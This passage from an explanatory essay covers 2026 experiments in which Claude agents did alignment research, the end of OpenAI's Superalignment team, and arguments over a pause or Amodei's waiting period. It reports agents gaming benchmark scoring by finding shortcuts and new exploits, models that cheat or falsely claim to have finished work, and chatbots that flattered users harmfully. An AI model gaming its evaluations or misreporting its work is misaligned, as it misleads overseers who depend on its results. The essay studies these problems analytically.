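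Some of the agents behaved like Shapira's student. On the mathematics problems, one found that the most common answer was often correct, so it could score well without using the supervisor's labels. The researchers had not predicted how the agents would game the scoring, and when they fixed one exploit, the agents found others. Methods that relied on such shortcuts even passed the tests on harder or different problems, which should have exposed them. Wen and colleagues now recommend testing the agents' ideas on entirely new datasets.

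The experiment also partly supports Leike, one of its authors. The researchers spent far less time understanding and checking the agents' methods than they would have needed to invent them. But the agents also succeeded in many directions that the researchers had expected to fail and might have rejected without a score. The researchers expect that training agents only on results will eventually produce ideas that are hard to verify, and they suggest training the agents to make their work understandable.

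The August 2026 experiment by Chen and colleagues used tougher tests. For each of ten alignment failures, such as deception or giving in to a user's false beliefs, five Claude agents tried to improve a small model on three to five public benchmarks. Their score was the geometric mean of the shares of the possible improvement they achieved:

score = (c₁ × c₂ × … × cₙ)^(1/n)

An agent that achieved 90% of the possible improvement on two benchmarks and none on a third would have an ordinary average of 60%, but its score would be zero. This scoring method makes it harder to succeed by exploiting one test. The precaution mattered because agents that worked on only one benchmark produced methods that didn't generalize. With several benchmarks, the top method for every failure also improved results on a test the agents had never seen.

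Chen and colleagues asked 28 safety researchers for ideas on seven of the failures. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favours the AI, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results and the AI's figure was the best of about 150 attempts. Giving the agents a human idea to start from made no difference.

They also had Claude Sonnet 5 write training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. This is a small-scale version of one step in bootstrapping. After about 60 hours, the model scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released.

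In these tests, fixed rules scored some of the benchmarks, and AI models graded others and ran the audits. No person judged any of the results, which avoids human raters' weaknesses but makes the results depend on the AI graders' judgement. Chen and colleagues fear that alignment will improve more slowly than capabilities, because the harder failures may appear only when an AI works for days, which would make each test take much longer. In its summary of the study, Anthropic called measuring the success of alignment research "enormously challenging".

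*Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026) divides the work into running experiments, making particular models more aligned, and conceptual research, which includes working out what to aim for and how to measure it. The agents in the 2026 experiments did the first two, and people did the conceptual research. Shapira's objection applies most directly to conceptual research, because nobody has a way to score whether a measure is a good one.

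*Aligning Autoresearch* (October 2026) examined AI agents that were creating benchmarks and found that people still played a crucial role, particularly in coming up with ideas. It also introduced HackBench, which tests whether research agents can locate cheating in a piece of work. Current agents weren't good enough at this, so people can't yet rely on them to catch an AI that cheats.

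## Whether companies would carry out the plan, and the pause Shapira wants instead

Good alignment research helps only if companies fund it and act on the results, even while their rivals keep releasing more powerful models. OpenAI promised in 2023 to fund this research, but by most accounts it broke the promise, and it closed the team doing the research within a year.

### How the Superalignment team ended

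Sutskever and Leike resigned in the same week in May 2024. OpenAI then disbanded the team and gave its roughly 25 remaining members other work in the company. Leike wrote on X that safety at OpenAI had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power.

For *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) interviewed six people familiar with the team, who all said it never got close to the promised 20%. It had an ordinary budget, which OpenAI reviewed every quarter, and managers routinely turned down its requests for more chips between reviews. The team still published the weak-to-strong experiments, but one source said the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

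The pledge was also vague. According to one of Kahn's sources, OpenAI never told the team whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or perhaps 1% or 2% for three years and the rest in the fourth. Tech Brew, summarizing a New Yorker investigation in April 2026, put the team's actual share at around 1% to 2%, on OpenAI's oldest hardware. That would be enough only under the third reading, and OpenAI closed the team after ten months, before the larger share would have been due.

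Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied to Leike on X. They thanked him and described an approach that, by Kahn's account, relied more on testing models under development than on theories about how to make later ones safe. OpenAI also said that it had moved the Superalignment researchers into its wider research organization, according to Holmes's *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*. This could help, because alignment researchers may learn more when they work beside the people who train the models. But once the researchers had no team or budget of their own, outsiders could no longer ask what share of the computing power they got.

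Several of them later left, including, according to Fortune (2024), Collin Burns and Jan Hendrik Kirchner, who had both worked on the weak-to-strong experiments. Leike and Kirchner went to Anthropic, where each co-wrote one of the 2026 studies of Claude agents doing alignment research. The research programme continued after the team ended, but only because a competitor wanted it.

Shapira also guessed at why the project collapsed, calling his explanation "my theory about what happened". He thought Sutskever, whom he credited with the project, belonged to a faction that was unhappy with Altman. Some of Kahn's reporting fits this. Sutskever voted to fire Altman in November 2023 and never returned to work after Altman got his job back. Kahn's sources said nobody else on the team had enough political influence to get it computing power, and five of them said the shortages got worse after the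 attempted firing. Another said the team had been short of computing power from the beginning, which would mean that even Sutskever couldn't get it what OpenAI had promised. None of this shows what Altman thought in July 2023, when as chief executive he presumably approved the pledge.

Computing power may not always be the main obstacle, since Anthropic's April 2026 experiment used only about $18,000 worth. A company can also fail to use methods that researchers already have. Stephen Casper, an incoming professor of public policy at Harvard, gave Shapira three examples from 2025 and early 2026. A version of ChatGPT flattered users so much that it sometimes coached them towards suicide, the chatbot Grok praised Hitler, and Grok later let people make nude images of others. Casper said researchers understood the first two problems well enough by the end of 2023 to prevent them, and that preventing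 the third required no research.

These cases support the practical objection better than the compute pledge does, because the companies had the knowledge and chips they needed. But Casper said that other companies had done a reasonably good job of preventing the ChatGPT failure, and the two companies concerned eventually fixed their failures. Public embarrassment probably helped, but it would help less with a failure that nobody outside the company could see.

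### The argument about time

Shapira thinks that even a company with good intentions is running out of time. In their December 2023 interview, Jaffee said some people who once shared Yudkowsky's fears had become less worried because RLHF was working well. Shapira replied that he changed his view only slightly each time AI did something new without a foom. He compared the situation to a game where the buzzer sounds when AI becomes better than humanity at solving problems. Every day that capabilities advance without a "massive alignment breakthrough" leaves less time, he said, and chips get faster even in months when nothing seems to happen.

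As he put it, the argument leaves out ordinary progress. Many small advances could bring a solution closer without any breakthrough, so what matters is which of the two kinds of research will finish first. The following numbers are an illustration and are not Shapira's. Suppose that, at today's speed, AI is four years from the buzzer and alignment needs ten years. AI then makes capabilities research c times faster and alignment research a times faster. Alignment finishes first only if

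10/a < 4/c, which means a/c > 2.5

If AI speeds up both alignment and capabilities research tenfold, time runs out in about five months, but alignment still needs a year. Automating research therefore doesn't help unless it speeds up alignment much more than capabilities. A company can work towards that by giving alignment more of its AI's time or by slowing its work on capabilities.

Shapira also said he would be less worried if AI progress turned out to be very slow, for example because it needed data centres a thousand times larger. There might then be time to do the alignment research. A pause is a way to create that time deliberately.

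### What Shapira proposes

In 2023, Shapira told Jaffee that the best chance might be a trusted version of the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. Top scientists would work together and take AI as seriously as the physicists had taken the bomb. He thought such a group could win the race between alignment and capabilities. He called the plan "fraught with peril" and agreed that it would centralize power, but he thought the alternative was worse. He also considered the plan politically unthinkable at the time.

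The Manhattan Project is an awkward model for caution. It began as a race to build a weapon before Germany did, and the scientists finished the weapon after Germany surrendered.

In June 2026, however, Shapira told Zhu that the "holy grail" would be to keep the AI companies but ban them from pushing the frontier of intelligence. They could still work on applications, safety, and narrow AI, which is built for a limited kind of task. Shapira, a member of PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt, also said the world should at least have a pause button ready. He compared AI development to shuffleboard in fog, where a longer push may score more points but nobody can see how far is too far.

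He thought every company could make a profit under the ban, because demand is high and they could stop spending on an arms race. But he noted that investors may be counting on several more rounds of better models, so a company worth a trillion dollars might be worth only $100 billion without them. A loss that large would give companies a strong reason to fight the ban, so a voluntary one is very unlikely.

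Shapira didn't discuss what the ban would do to the automated research plan, but much of the plan could survive. Companies could run any number of copies of their existing models on alignment problems, but they couldn't bootstrap by building a stronger AI researcher and repeating the step. The government would also have to decide what counts as safety research. Zhu agreed that the work is dual-use, since a technique for steering a model's behaviour can also make the model more capable.

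The ban would help alignment only if researchers used the time well, and Shapira doubts that they are working on the right things. He told Zhu that much of current safety research felt "kinda fake", because he expects the personality quirks of today's models to matter little once AI is very good at reaching goals. He wants more work on what he calls "intellidynamics", the study of how any system that is very good at reaching goals should behave, regardless of its internal workings. Zhu replied that interpretability still matters and that techniques for studying much smarter systems don't exist yet.

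Still, Shapira wants more alignment research. Casper supports a pause too, but he would also halt research into aligning superintelligence with its creators' goals, presumably because he worries about a handful of companies controlling it. Shapira begged him not to add this to the debate, since he was already busy arguing that "the alignment teams aren't doing enough".

### The case against a pause

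Opponents argue that a pause would harm the alignment research it is supposed to help. Researchers learn by testing methods on models and correcting what goes wrong, and a pause would limit them to existing models. Critics made this argument in September 2023, when the best public model was GPT-4. They said that before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, researchers had nothing like a general AI to experiment on and spent years on theories that turned out to be of little use.

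This argument is weaker now. A pause in 2023 would have left researchers with GPT-4, but a pause today would leave them with models that can do days of research and still sometimes cheat or lie about having finished. Researchers would have plenty of failures to study, but not those that appear only in more capable models. Shapira fears those failures most, but his DNA example suggests that building a more capable model to study them could be fatal.

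Hardware is a more stubborn difficulty. If the computing power that a dollar buys doubles every two and a half years, a ten-year pause that leaves chip development alone ends with chips that are

2^(10/2.5) = 16

times better value. Companies could then train much more powerful models as soon as the pause ended, and researchers would lose the chance to learn from the steps in between. Shapira himself counted faster chips as a reason that time was running out, so by his own reasoning a ban on frontier models would also need to limit chips or their use.

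Critics also expect rivals to keep working on AI during a pause. Work might move to countries with looser rules or to hidden laboratories, and some critics fear that a worldwide pause would need a global authority powerful enough to become a permanent tyranny. In 2023, Shapira complained that people treat competition with China as an axiom, and asked whether he could have an axiom that AI is going to kill everyone. It's fair to ask people to weigh both dangers, but his reply doesn't explain how a pause would bind China. Zhu also thought coordination looked hard, though he said he would probably press the pause button anyway.

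Zhu disagreed more sharply when Shapira suggested shaming people who work at AI companies as traitors to humanity. Zhu feared this would drive away safety researchers along with everyone else, and said there would be no safety research without safety teams at the leading companies. That is an exaggeration, since Zhu's own programme does safety research outside those companies. But outsiders can't do all of it. For example, Wen and colleagues could test a method with Anthropic's production systems only because the company let them.

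Zhu was open to stigma aimed only at people working on recursive self-improvement, though he didn't know how to limit it to them. His defence of safety teams is a good argument against shaming whole companies, but not against the ban, which would let those teams keep working. Zhu said he could support the ban.

### Amodei's waiting period

Some company leaders now accept part of the argument about time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower progress in capabilities so that "risk prevention has time to keep up". But in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, expects it to bring great benefits, and believes people can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe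 otherwise.

He proposed a waiting period instead. Once a company has a significantly more capable model, the law would bar it for perhaps 60 to 90 days from using that model to improve the capabilities of later ones. A government agency could make the wait much longer. Amodei wants to prevent AI models from building their own successors without human intervention or understanding.

Because the rule applies to capabilities research, a company could apparently use the new model for alignment research from the first day. That would speed up alignment more than capabilities, as the plan requires.

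Anthropic has promised to try a 14-day version voluntarily. This is easier to check than OpenAI's 20% because it has a definite length, but Anthropic still decides which models advance the frontier and which research is about capabilities. Amodei also wants the law to give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees, so they can check such decisions.

Häggström (2026) harshly criticized the 14 days in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He had compared Amodei's September proposal to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 50 while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. After the November essay, he thought 85 would have been more accurate than 50, whereas he wants the driver to stop.

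Two analyses estimate how much time the waits would gain. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) gives median delays to the full automation of AI research and to the automation of nearly all white-collar work. He generously assumes that the longer wait starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Gould and Bostock (2026) estimate the delay to superintelligence in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*.

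| Wait | AI research fully automated (Lifland) | Nearly all white-collar work automated (Lifland) | Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks later | about 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months later | about 3.5 to 5 months later | 126 days later, for a 60-day wait |

The delays are short because companies would continue their research with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. The two analyses aren't independent, since both rely on modelling by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group for which Lifland writes. He also stresses that his figures are very uncertain. But the estimated delays are much shorter than Amodei hoped for. In September he wrote that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and 126 days is about a third of a year.

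Lifland welcomes the waiting period but thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the United States' lead over China. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China insisted on racing, he would resume as slowly as the United States could without losing. Lifland's plan deals with the problem of rivals more directly than Shapira did, because the pause could end if China refused to join.
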